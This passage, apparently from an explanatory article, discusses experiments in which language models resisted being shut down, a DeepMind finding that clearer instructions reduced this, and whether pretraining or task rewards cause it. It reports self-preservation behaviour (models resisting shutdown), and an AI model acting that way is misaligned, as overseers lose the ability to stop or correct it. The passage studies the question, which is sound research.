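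The wording of the instructions strongly affected the results, which complicates this explanation. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind examined an early version of the test and found that the models they studied stopped resisting when the instructions clearly said that allowing shutdown took priority over the tasks. Those models may have treated shutdown as an obstacle to their assignment, without having any general tendency to preserve themselves. In the later experiments, clearer instructions reduced resistance, but some models still resisted.

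Even persistent resistance from a language model wouldn't show where the behaviour came from. The model's initial training text includes many stories about people and machines that try to stay alive, and its later training rewards it for finishing tasks. Researchers would need to compare models with the same initial training but different later rewards to separate the two influences. The Breakout agent was not trained on such text, so its tendency to stay alive must have come from its reward and its experience of the game.
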